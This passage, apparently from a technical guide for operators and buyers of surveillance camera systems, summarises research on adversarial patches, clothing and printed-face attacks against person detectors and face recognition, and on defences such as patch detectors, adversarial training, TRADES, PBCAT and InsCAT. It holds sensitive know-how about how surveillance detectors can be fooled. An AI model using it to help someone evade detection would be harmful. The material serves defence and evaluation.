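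For methods that adapted only the model's last layer, uncertainty separated right from wrong answers too poorly for the alarm to work. Another measure, the distance to the nearest typical example of a class, worked better. The assumption also failed throughout the severe-noise test when the model did not adapt at all. This failure matters more for surveillance because many operators run a fixed, approved version. For them, this method has weaker support than regularly collecting a small sample of true labels.

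### Signs of a patch

The methods above look for a rise in average errors, but an attacker may need the system to miss them only once. A patch detector instead searches each frame for a region that looks like an adversarial pattern. Some defences then mask that region so the person detector can work on the rest of the frame.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94 kinds of patch, 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. The detectors' average AP50 for people was 30.7% under attack without a defence. The table gives results for five of the nine defences in the main comparison.

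| Defence | Approach | Average AP50 | Lowest AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model finds regions unlike normal images | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Segmentation model outlines suspicious regions | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Trained detector looks for patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Smooths areas with abrupt pixel changes | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| DIFFender | Image-generating model locates and removes patches | 56.2% | 12.0% |

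PAD takes about 30 seconds per image. A camera recording 25 frames a second would produce 750 more frames in that time, so PAD could help investigators afterwards but could not protect a live feed.

A defence's accuracy at locating patches was a poor measure of how well it protected the person detector. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, gave the best protection. PAD did less well in tests with printed patches because it sometimes misclassified people as patches and erased them. A buyer should therefore ask for the detector's AP50 for people after the defence has run, both with and without an attack.

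Natural-looking patches were harder to remove, but they also reduced detection accuracy less. Without any defence, two kinds left AP50 at 71% and 73%, while three more conspicuous kinds lowered it to between 34% and 44%. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their more varied collection of patches and raised AP50 by an average of 15 points. Some defences still fail against an attacker who knows how they work.

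The printed-patch test used 30 patches and 540 frames from a phone, so it is weak evidence of how a detector would perform on a street camera in rain. A patch detector may also mistake ordinary clothes for an attack. If it wrongly flags one person in 1,000, a deployment that scans 20,000 people will produce about 20 false flags, quite possibly without any real attack, so a flag should lead to a review of the clip rather than a police stop.

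### Faces printed on clothing

A face printed on a T-shirt can confuse a face recognition system because the face detector may treat it as real. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) used 1,608 images of people wearing 100 different shirts and 152 genuine images of 19 people. Three common face detectors found the printed faces more than 99% of the time.

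Earlier checks examined only the cropped face. The best of them had an equal error rate of about 12.5%, meaning it could be set to accept about 12.5% of attacks and reject the same share of genuine faces. Ibsen and colleagues used the whole picture. Their software draws one box around the face and another around the person, then compares the positions of the top edges. A real face is near the top of the body, and a printed one is much lower. This check separated every attack from every genuine image in the collection.

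The method made no mistakes on 152 genuine images, but by the rule of three, its false-flag rate could still be as high as about 2%, or 400 flags in a crowd of 20,000. The true limit is higher because the images show only 19 people. All the pictures were taken in a bright room with a white wall, and the method assumes that only one person is in view, as at a border gate. On a street, a child standing in front of an adult would look like a face printed low on a body.

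A street system would first have to match each face to its body, and that version needs its own test. Until it is tested, operators can check for printed faces when they compare the two pictures in an alert. They should see the whole person as well as the cropped face, and record faces on shirts, posters and buses under a separate code.

### When components disagree

A tracker predicts where a person will be in the next frame. If the detector loses someone in the middle of an open platform, with nothing in front of them, the software can save the clip for review. Losing someone at a doorway or behind a pillar is normal, so engineers should mark those areas in advance.

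This check fails if the detector never finds the person, because the tracker then has nothing to follow. A second sensor can help reveal these misses. Suppose a railway's video detector normally counts 980 people for every 1,000 counted by a thermal camera, and the figure falls to 930 one evening. Something has changed, although the counts don't show which sensor is wrong.

Two sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. If video misses 2% of people and the thermal camera misses 5%, independent failures would leave only 0.1% missed by both. Heavy rain could affect both at once and make that figure much higher. *Seasons in Drift* reports correlations with temperature and humidity that suggest thermal cameras also perform worse on some days, so the railway should compare the sensors under similar weather.

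### Finding the cause of an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm, staff should save the evidence before they clean a lens, restart the software or restore an old version. They should then find out whether errors have risen. For the railway, that could mean checking 90 random clips that day instead of the usual ten. If the danger is immediate, staff should switch to manual checks or suspend the system while they investigate.

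A sudden change at one camera suggests a fault in that camera, while a change at every camera after an update suggests that the software is the cause. Staff can compare fixed landmarks in a camera's view with a reference picture to see whether the camera has moved. They can also run a stored set of test clips through the live software. If the scores differ from last month's, the software or its settings have changed. If they are the same, the cause is probably in the new footage.

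If the test clips give the same scores as before, staff check whether the scene has changed by comparing the footage with earlier footage from the same hour, season and weather. Scaffolding, a new street lamp or low sun usually affects one place or time of day. If the change is harmless, staff should create a new reference set but keep the old one, because small changes could otherwise add up to a large one without anyone noticing.

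**Population change.** The picture may look normal even though the crowd is denser, its demographic mix has changed or the watchlist is longer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of such changes from those of data faults by reproducing each on cases with known labels. Suppose a detector errs on 2% of clips from quiet periods and 6% from busy ones. If the busy share rises from 30% to 50%, the expected error rate rises from 3.2% to 4%. If adding the blur of a dirty lens to the same clips raises the error rate to 9%, cleaning the lens should remove about five points. In tests on real data with simulated faults, Leest and colleagues found that separating the two causes generally improved such estimates.

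An investigation into a suspected attack usually starts with a single odd clip. Staff look for an unexplained missed detection near a visible pattern, a disagreement between sensors, or the same pattern at several sites. An altered video stream may affect everyone in view, so they should also compare the camera's internal recording with what reached the server. A covered lens could be the result of vandalism or a stray plastic bag, and brightness measurements cannot show whether it was deliberate.

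| Cause | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|
| Camera or software fault | Stills from before and after; brightness, texture and their normal values; day or night mode; software version, settings and system log |
| Scene change | Dated reference pictures; weather and lighting; a random sample of checked clips |
| Population change | Totals by score band, crowd density and estimated group; watchlist version and length |
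| Attack | Original footage without further compression; a digital fingerprint of each file; software copy and settings; records from other sensors; a log of everyone who handled the files |

Investigating a suspected attack may require footage that identifies people, so the force should keep only the relevant minutes, restrict access to them and set a deletion date. If nobody can explain the alarm within the time allowed in the monitoring plan, staff should record the cause as unknown and follow the plan's rule on suspension. Recording it as an attack just because they found no fault would mislead the next investigator.

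## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training starts while engineers are still fitting the model, whereas the checks described so far run on a live system. For each training image, software searches for a small change that causes the model to make a mistake, then adjusts the model's parameters so that it does better on the altered image. The search targets the latest version of the model, so the attacks adapt as the model improves.

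### An example with two inputs

Suppose a very simple person detector takes two measurements and computes this score:

2 × (first input) − 1 × (second input) − 0.5

A positive score means the detector reports a person. For the inputs 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 0.3, so the detector correctly reports a person. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.15 would lower the first to 0.35 and raise the second to 0.35. This reduces the score by 0.15 × (2 + 1) = 0.45, to −0.15, and the detector misses the person.

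A second model has weights 1 and 0 and a constant of −0.2. It also gives the original inputs a score of 0.3, but the same attacker can lower that score by at most 0.15, so the answer doesn't change.

With a common loss function, ln(1 + e^(−score)) for a positive case, both models have a loss of 0.55 on this example, so ordinary training favours neither. Adversarial training favours the second model because its loss on the worst altered inputs is 0.62, compared with 0.77 for the first.

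The second model is more robust because it ignores one of the inputs, but this can also make it wrong. If the inputs 0.5 and 0.7 mean that nobody is there, the first model correctly gives a score of −0.2, while the second still gives 0.3 and reports a person.

Real images are far more vulnerable than this example because they have many more inputs. A colour picture 100 pixels square has 30,000 values. If each has a weight of only 0.001, positive or negative, an attacker who shifts every value by 0.03 in the worst direction moves the score by 0.9. On a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.03 is roughly the perturbation budget of 8 used earlier.

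### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, θ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from the first section. E is the average over images x and their labels y, so the formula gives the parameters θ with the lowest average worst-case loss. Ordinary training minimises the same average with δ fixed at zero. Work on problems of this kind goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the late 1930s.

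If the worst-case loss were close to zero on every image, no attack within the budget could fool the model. Engineers can't confirm this by training alone, because their search may miss the worst change to an image and their training images are only a sample of what the camera will film.

### The search and the update

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The software moves every value a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any value that has left the budget. It repeats this several times before it updates the model:

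```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ = random changes between −ε and ε
    repeat K times:
        g = gradient of L(x + δ, θ, y) with respect to δ
        δ = δ + step size × sign(g)
        clip every value of δ to between −ε and ε
    h = gradient of L(x + δ, θ, y) with respect to θ
    θ = θ − learning rate × h
```

(A real program also keeps every pixel within its legal range.)

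In the first two-input model, with no random start and a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the inputs from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.3, and the score falls from 0.3 to 0. A second full step would reach 0.3 and 0.4, but the budget limits the inputs to 0.35 and 0.35, where the score is −0.15. The search finds the exact worst case for this model because the best direction never changes. In a neural network, the direction changes from point to point, so the search can end at a change that is bad but not the worst.

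Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The searches ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that a search guided by gradients rarely misses a much worse change, but it doesn't rule one out.

Danskin's theorem would justify updating the model with the gradient at the worst altered image, but it assumes that the loss is smooth and that the worst case is found exactly, and neither condition holds here. The case for the update therefore rests partly on experiments, in which the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

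### Progress since 2017

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using a budget of 8 and seven attack steps of size 2. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, but models trained that way usually score close to zero under such an attack.

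The basic loop has hardly changed, and most of the gains have come from more data, larger networks and better settings. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a large network on 500 million images, most of them made by an image generator. They used ten search steps and kept a running average of the parameters, which smooths out the last updates. The model reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

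Progress on this benchmark then slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the models on RobustBench, a public ranking. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, and none of the 98 models in that category was newer than 2024.

Few camera suppliers could train on 500 million images. A cheaper approach is to take a model already trained on a large collection and continue with adversarial training on a smaller one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 240 combinations of starting model, loss and training method on six image classification tasks. Updating all the parameters worked best overall. When computing was scarce, the best starting point was a model that had already had adversarial training.

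### Choosing the budget and the number of steps

In the two-input example, an attacker can fool the first model with a budget above 0.1 but needs a budget above 0.3 to fool the second. Training with a small budget may therefore give little protection against a stronger attacker, but a large budget can stop the model learning at all. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that training a face recognition model made no progress at a budget of 16. Training went better when they started with a budget of 4 and doubled it in stages. On road signs, this staged training still failed at a budget of 32, and the model misclassified more than 90% of clean images.

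The task is impossible if the budget lets an attacker shift each pixel by more than half its range, because they can then turn every picture the same grey. Much smaller changes can also alter what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team and the AI model GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best model at a budget of 8. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. By their estimate, people would get only about 90% of the full altered test set right, so 100% robust accuracy isn't a sensible target there. Distant faces, which also have few pixels, may have the same problem.

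Researchers use a budget of 8 by convention to compare models on CIFAR-10. It does not measure what someone could do to a street camera, so a buyer should ask why the supplier chose its figure.

Adversarial training can also fail when the network is too small. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong search could give the same answer for every image, even though they learned well with ordinary training. This is a risk for models small enough to run inside a camera.

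More search steps produce stronger attacks, but the benefit levels off. Wu and colleagues saw a negligible difference between 7 steps and 50 in tests of their face recognition models. The steps must also be long enough to cover, together, the full range of allowed changes. With a budget of 8, a pixel's change can range from −8 to 8, a distance of 16. Ten steps of size 2 can cover that distance, but seven cannot.

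### TRADES

The min-max objective trains only on altered images and has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one in a method called TRADES:

min over θ of E[ L(x, θ, y) + β × max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D(x, x + δ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. D measures the difference between the model's outputs on the clean and altered images, and the weight β sets how much that difference counts.

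The two terms correspond to two kinds of error. Suppose a model gets 15 of 100 clean images wrong, and an attacker could flip its answer on 35 of the 85 it gets right. Its error rate under attack is 15% + 35% = 50%. Minimizing the first term reduces the 15%, and minimizing the second reduces the 35%.

An artificial example from the same paper shows why accuracy and robustness can conflict. Inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. An attacker can always flip the answer of a classifier that is perfect on clean inputs, because every input is within ε of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer. A β near zero leads to the first classifier, and a very large β to the second.

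On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8 and a 20-step attack, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the weight:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 5. The trade-off depends on the task. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

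The second term doesn't use the label, so camera operators such as the railway from the earlier sections could use unchecked clips to make their detectors' output more stable. They would still need labelled clips to teach the detectors what the right output is.

### Why training takes longer, and how "free" training avoids it

To compute a gradient, the software runs the image forward through the network and then works backward from the loss. Ordinary training does this once per image in each round. Adversarial training with ten search steps does it ten times to find the attack and once more to update the parameters, so it needs eleven times as many passes. The increase in computation can be slightly smaller, because a search step doesn't need gradients for the parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues say ten-step training takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

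Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that most of the computation in adversarial training produces gradients that the software uses for only one purpose. A single backward pass can compute how the loss depends on both the model's parameters and the image's pixels. Their method uses both results to update the model and strengthen the attack after every pass.

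One pass gives the attack only one step, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row and lets the attack's changes build up. To keep the total work constant, it divides the number of rounds through the data by m. If m is 8, 200 rounds become 25, and each round trains on every batch eight times. The last changes made to one batch become the starting point for the next.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8. The seven-step model is from Mądry and colleagues.

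| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Seven-step search | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

Free training took 13 hours instead of nearly four days and matched the robustness of the seven-step model. It compared less favourably in the later *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which applied the same general speed-ups to both methods. The seven-step search then reached 82.5% clean and 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while free training reached 78.4% and 46.2% in 21 minutes. A team with time for the longer run may get a better model from it. Free training is most useful where the full search would take too much computation. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reuses gradients as free training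 does to train object detectors against patches.

### Overfitting to the training attack

Wong and colleagues also tried a single-step search that starts from a random change. With a step size of 10, they reached 83.8% clean and 46.1% robust accuracy in 12 minutes. With a step size of 16, clean accuracy rose to 86.1% but robust accuracy fell to zero.

Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The model learns to resist the narrow set of changes that a one-step search produces, but a multi-step attack still succeeds every time. A developer who tested the model only with the one-step attack could easily believe it was robust. The problem persists, and *SORA* (2026) still includes basic one-step training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods overcome it.

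Multi-step training has a slower problem called robust overfitting, in which training for too long makes the model more vulnerable to attacks on new images. Ordinary training can usually continue for as long as engineers like without harming accuracy on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the error rate under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 43.2% partway through adversarial training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, even as the loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error rate under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5% at a budget of 4.

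The remedy is early stopping, in which engineers regularly attack the model during training, using images set aside for the purpose, and keep the version that does best. These images must be separate from the final test images. Rice and colleagues picked their best figures on the test images, so those figures are slightly better than they should be.

Early stopping also accounts for much of TRADES's apparent advantage over the basic method. When training stopped at its best point, the basic method had an error rate of 43.2% under attack, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES. TRADES still performed better overall in the 2025 comparison of pretrained models, especially for large models, so it remains a reasonable choice.

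### Attacks the model was not trained on

The training objective covers only the changes that the budget allows. A limit on each pixel, written ℓ∞, allows a faint change everywhere. Another common limit, ℓ1, caps the sum of the changes, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a great deal. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models with several kinds of limit. Robust accuracy was lower than the ℓ∞ result by 12.3 points on average across all the limits and by 23.5 points for the worst limit. The ℓ1 attacks consistently did the most damage to models trained with ℓ∞ limits.

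Physical attacks differ even more from faint changes to every pixel. Wu and colleagues trained face recognition models with PGD and then attacked them with patterned spectacle frames that covered 6.5% of the picture. Under strong attacks, even the most robust model identified fewer than 40% of faces correctly. The same kinds of model did much better against the attacks they had trained on, which suggests that the low accuracy came from the mismatch between those attacks and the frames, not from a failure of training. The test involved only ten people, so the exact figure may not hold for a large watchlist.

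Training a model against one attack can also protect it against similar ones. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, retrained models on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. This protected the models against new shapes but not new colours. A supplier that trains on one family of printed patterns should therefore test on patterns that differ in colour as well as shape.

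### Data augmentation and certified defences

Ordinary data augmentation also trains a model on altered images, such as crops, mirror images and pictures with added noise, but it picks the alterations at random. In the two-input example, a random change within the budget fools the first model about once in 16 tries, while a deliberately chosen one always does. With 30,000 inputs the gap is much larger, because random changes to individual inputs mostly cancel out. Together they would typically move the score in the earlier example by about 0.003, while the worst change would move it by 0.9.

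In the TRADES experiments, a model trained with random noise had 94.6% accuracy on clean inputs and 0.15% under adversarial attack. Augmentation provides no assurance against someone looking for the model's weaknesses, but it can reduce errors caused by ordinary blur or poor light, and engineers routinely combine it with adversarial training.

Adversarial training gives better evidence, but not proof, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure. A certified defence proves that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's answer for a particular image. In the two-input example, the second model's score is 0.3 and can fall by at most 0.15, which proves, without trying any attacks, that its answer cannot change within the budget.

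Proofs are much harder for neural networks, and exact methods can become too slow for large ones. A faster method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each layer could produce. For the second model, the inputs could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65 and from 0.05 to 0.35, so the score must be between 0.15 and 0.45. Over many layers, the calculated ranges can become far wider than the real ones, and the method may then fail to certify an answer even though no attack could change it.

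Randomised smoothing scales better. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, a theorem guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that no small change to the image could change it. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 copies per image. At 25 frames a second, that would mean 25,000 classifications a second for each camera.

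The guarantees also cover fewer images. Shafahi and colleagues cite an early smoothing result that certified 12% of ImageNet pictures against changes roughly equivalent to a budget of 2. Wong and colleagues used adversarial training to reach 43% robust accuracy at that budget, measured by attacking the model. The comparison is rough, partly because the certificate also covers some changes outside that budget, but it gives an idea of how much coverage can be lost when a proof is required.

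A certificate shows only that a model's answer is stable, and a stable answer can still be wrong. It also applies only to the stated kind of change, so a proof about faint noise does not cover a printed pattern. Certificates against patches exist, but Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certified methods worked only for very small perturbations and were slow to run. For now, a supplier that says its live person detector is robust to printed patterns is probably relying on attack tests.

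## Training person detectors and face recognition models

A threat model in which an attacker can change every pixel slightly is wrong for a street camera, because a passer-by cannot edit the video. Passers-by control what they wear and carry, where they can use any colours they like, but not the pavement or the other people in view. The lens and the video compression would also smooth away many faint changes.

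A person might fill a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high in a 1,920 by 1,080 frame. An attacker with a perturbation budget of 8 could shift all 2.1 million pixels in the frame by about 3% of their range. With a printed shirt, the attacker could change less than 1% of the pixels, but each by about 32 times as much.

The spectacle-frame test by Wu and colleagues suggests that training a model against faint noise prepares it poorly for an attack such as a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern. The most robust of the models they trained this way also correctly identified fewer than 70% of unaltered faces, compared with 99% for the original model. Randomised smoothing gave even less protection, with accuracy below 20% under fairly weak versions of the spectacle-frame attack.

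### Training on covered faces

Wu and colleagues responded in 2020 by training on visible obstructions. Their software covers about 10% of each training picture of a face with a single rectangle containing an adversarial pattern. It chooses the position by trying a plain grey rectangle all over the picture and picking the place where the loss rises most. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist 30 positions and tries only those.

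Models trained this way resisted the spectacle frames far better than models trained on faint noise, even though the frames, unlike the shapes used in training, are not rectangular. They also remained highly robust when a patch covered 20% of the face. On stop signs, their accuracy under strong sticker attacks stayed above 90% (about 85% with the shortlist), while the best model trained on faint noise fell below 50%.

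The tests were narrow because the researchers drew the glasses and stickers onto digital photographs, and the face model only had to choose among ten people it had been trained to recognize. A person detector also has to handle several people in one frame, and searching for a good position then takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues calculate that, for each object, an update requires one pass through the network for every position tried and one for every attack step. Ten people, 30 positions and 30 steps therefore require 600 passes.

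### PBCAT step by step

At the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, Li and colleagues presented Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training (PBCAT), a method that trains detectors with less computation. It needs one pass per update, however many people are in the picture.

For each labelled box, the software places a square patch at a random position, usually near the middle. Each side of the patch is about 28% of the box's diagonal, so in a 100 by 200 pixel box the patch is 63 pixels wide and covers about a fifth of the area. If the position weren't random, the detector could learn to predict the box from the patch and do well in training without getting better at finding people. Each box has only a 50% chance of receiving a patch, so the detector also trains on unaltered objects.

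The software then divides the square into 64 smaller ones, computes the average size of the gradient in each, and keeps the 32 with the largest values. Changes to these squares affect the loss most, so the attack can target the detector's weak points without testing positions one by one. In the example, it alters about a tenth of the box.

Next, the software adds faint noise over the whole image:

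altered image = x + M × δ_patch + δ_all

M is 1 inside the selected squares and 0 elsewhere. On a scale of 0 to 255, δ_patch can change a value by up to 64 and δ_all by up to 4.

The faint noise prepares the detector for adversarial clothing, which covers most of a person. It reaches every part of the body and leaves the person visible. When Li and colleagues doubled the side of the square patch, in a version with 16 sub-patches, AP50 against one clothing texture fell from 50.8% to 24.6%. They suspect that a patch this large covers so much of the person that the detector has little left to learn from.

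To save time, PBCAT reuses gradients as free training does, repeating every batch eight times.

A detector has a backbone, which turns pixels into features, and further layers that use those features to draw boxes. For PBCAT, Li and colleagues started with a backbone that had already had adversarial training on ImageNet, then trained the detector on 118,287 everyday photographs of 80 kinds of object. They consider such a backbone necessary for successful adversarial training of detectors.

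### Results against patches and clothing

The main tests used Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes regions, then examines each one. One attack placed a printed patch on people in the Inria photograph collection. In the other two, a computer-generated person wore an adversarial outfit, with either a repeating print or a camouflage-like pattern, and was placed in real background scenes. All three attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker knew the detector and its defence. The table gives AP50 for detecting people and includes four of the ten defences that work without adversarial training.

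| Defence | Patch | Repeating print | Camouflage | Clean, Inria | Clean, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 96.2% | 86.4% |
| LGS | 24.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 95.9% | 86.4% |
| NAPGuard | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 96.1% | 81.1% |
| Jedi | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| FNC | 53.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% | 96.8% | 81.9% |
| Training on faint noise | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% | 95.9% | 92.5% |
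| PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% | 95.4% | 92.5% |

PBCAT doubled AP50 under the patch attack but lowered it by 0.8 points on clean Inria photographs. On the clean synthetic scenes, AP50 rose by six points. The patches probably didn't cause that gain, because training on faint noise with much the same recipe produced the same figure.

The methods differed most clearly in the clothing results. None of the ten defences without adversarial training scored above 6% against either outfit, so the detectors effectively failed to find the person. Most of these defences look for or try to suppress a small suspicious region, but the outfits cover the whole body. NAPGuard and LGS had both averaged over 70% in the comparison of patch defences described earlier, but here they scored only 47.0% and 24.1% against a patch. The two studies used different detectors and patches, but much of the gap is probably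 because the attacker here knew the defence.

Training on faint noise protected better against adversarial clothing than any of the purpose-built defences. Training with the wrong threat model therefore still provides some protection, though much less than training with a suitable one.

The outfit still lowers the detector's AP50 from 92.5% to 60.2%, which is far from safe. Li and colleagues also used MS-COCO, a more varied set of photographs, for training and general testing. When patches covered only 1% to 5% of each box in these photographs, AP50 for people was 34.5% with PBCAT, compared with 17.5% for ordinary training and 30.1% for training on faint noise. A railway that looked only at the Inria patch results would overestimate how well PBCAT protects a detector.

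### Which parts of PBCAT matter

Li and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method missing.

| Training images | Patch | Repeating print | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Square patch and faint noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Half the sub-patches, chosen at random | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Half the sub-patches, chosen by gradient | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

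(For the complete method against the repeating print, the paper gives 63.3% in two of its tables and 60.2% elsewhere.)

Training on patches alone did not help, even against patch attacks. The resulting detector scored 35.4%, slightly below the undefended one. Most of the improvement against patches came from the faint noise, and most of the improvement against clothing came from choosing sub-patches by gradient.

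The results are sensitive to the settings. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of half cut AP50 against the repeating print to 19.0%, and keeping 30% cut it to 43.7%. Treating every pixel as its own sub-patch gave 20.4% against the repeating print but 59.4% against camouflage, which was slightly better than the standard version. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same three attacks used in the main results, so the chosen version may do less well against other attacks.

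### Other detectors

PBCAT does not require a particular detector structure. Li and colleagues also tried it on FCOS, which predicts boxes in a single stage, and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

| Detector | Training | Patch | Repeating print | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS | Faint noise | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
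| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR | Faint noise | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

PBCAT had the best results in every column, but each detector still had a serious weakness. Camouflage defeated FCOS most of the time, and the repeating print defeated DN-DETR. FCOS gained only about four points against patches. A buyer could not have predicted this from the Faster R-CNN results, and so needs figures for the detector that the supplier actually sells.

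These attackers had access to the detector's internals. An outsider would more likely design a patch against a public model and hope that it also worked on the deployed one. Two patches made against an ordinary Faster R-CNN, using methods designed to transfer between models, reduced its AP50 to 31.7% and 54.4%. The version trained with PBCAT scored 90.9% and 86.3% against the same patches. These scores are close to its accuracy on clean images and are probably a better guide to what a casual attacker could achieve.

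### Training time and real clothing

Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight NVIDIA 3090 graphics processors, compared with 34 hours on faint noise. FCOS took 38 hours with PBCAT, and DN-DETR took 48. Li and colleagues attribute the extra time mainly to patch selection, which ran on the CPU and could be made faster. These times exclude the adversarial training of the backbone, which other researchers had already done and published.

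Testing with real clothes was very limited. The developers of the two clothing attacks supplied four videos of people in adversarial outfits, indoors and outdoors. When Li and colleagues ran the detectors on these videos, the ordinary one often missed the people and the hardened one found them in most frames. The paper gives no detection rate for the videos.

It justifies relying on digital tests by arguing that printing errors and changes in lighting weaken an attack, so a detector that copes with the digital version should cope better with the printed one. This is reasonable for the pattern itself, but rain, distance and poor light also make the person harder to see, with or without a pattern, and the digital scenes leave that out. A detector on a station platform could therefore face a weaker attack than it did in the test and still miss more people.

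Li and colleagues did not test PBCAT on the YOLO family of detectors, which are popular for live video. YOLO backbones are custom designs, and the researchers knew of no adversarially trained versions to start from. They expected the method to work on YOLO, given enough computing power.

*TRACE*, a method for adversarial fine-tuning, partly fills that gap. It is based on the premise that ordinary adversarial training overfits to particular patches. During fine-tuning, it treats a patch's position, rotation and brightness as confounders, incidental properties that the model might wrongly learn to rely on, and removes their influence with instrumental variable regression, a statistical technique. On YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, it outperformed conventional defences against adaptive and unfamiliar patches, and it also held up in a physical test. The patches were small and local, so a YOLO user concerned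 about attacks that cover a whole outfit would need a separate test.

### When the pattern becomes evidence of a person

Adversarial training can teach a detector to treat an adversarial pattern as evidence of a person if every such pattern in the training images is on a person. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) call this a patch texture shortcut in *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing*. A detector that has learned this shortcut will find people in adversarial clothes, but may also report a person when the fabric is just hanging on a rail.

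In tests published in July 2026, a baseline called AT-Mix had a false positive rate of 46.9% on textures with no person in them. A railway detector hardened against attack but prone to the same error could stop trains because of a poster. An attacker could also easily exploit the error to flood operators with false alerts.

Huang and colleagues also think the shortcut makes a detector worse at resisting other attacks. There is no reason to expect a detector that relies on recognising familiar patterns to do well on a new one.

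InsCAT trains a person detector on three kinds of images: a person in an adversarial texture, the same person without it, and the texture without a person. It pulls the features of the two images of the person together and pushes the texture's features away from both. The detector can therefore lower its loss only by using what the two images of the person have in common. Other parts of the method keep the attacks strong as the detector improves.

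InsCAT reduced the false positive rate on images of texture alone from 46.9% to 7.3%. Its average precision was 82.3%, 11.1 points above the strongest baseline, when tested against eight independently generated textures on people rendered into street scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset. With printed garments, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of people found, was 96.6%, and its false positive rate was 1.8%. The method improved all three families of detector trained with it.

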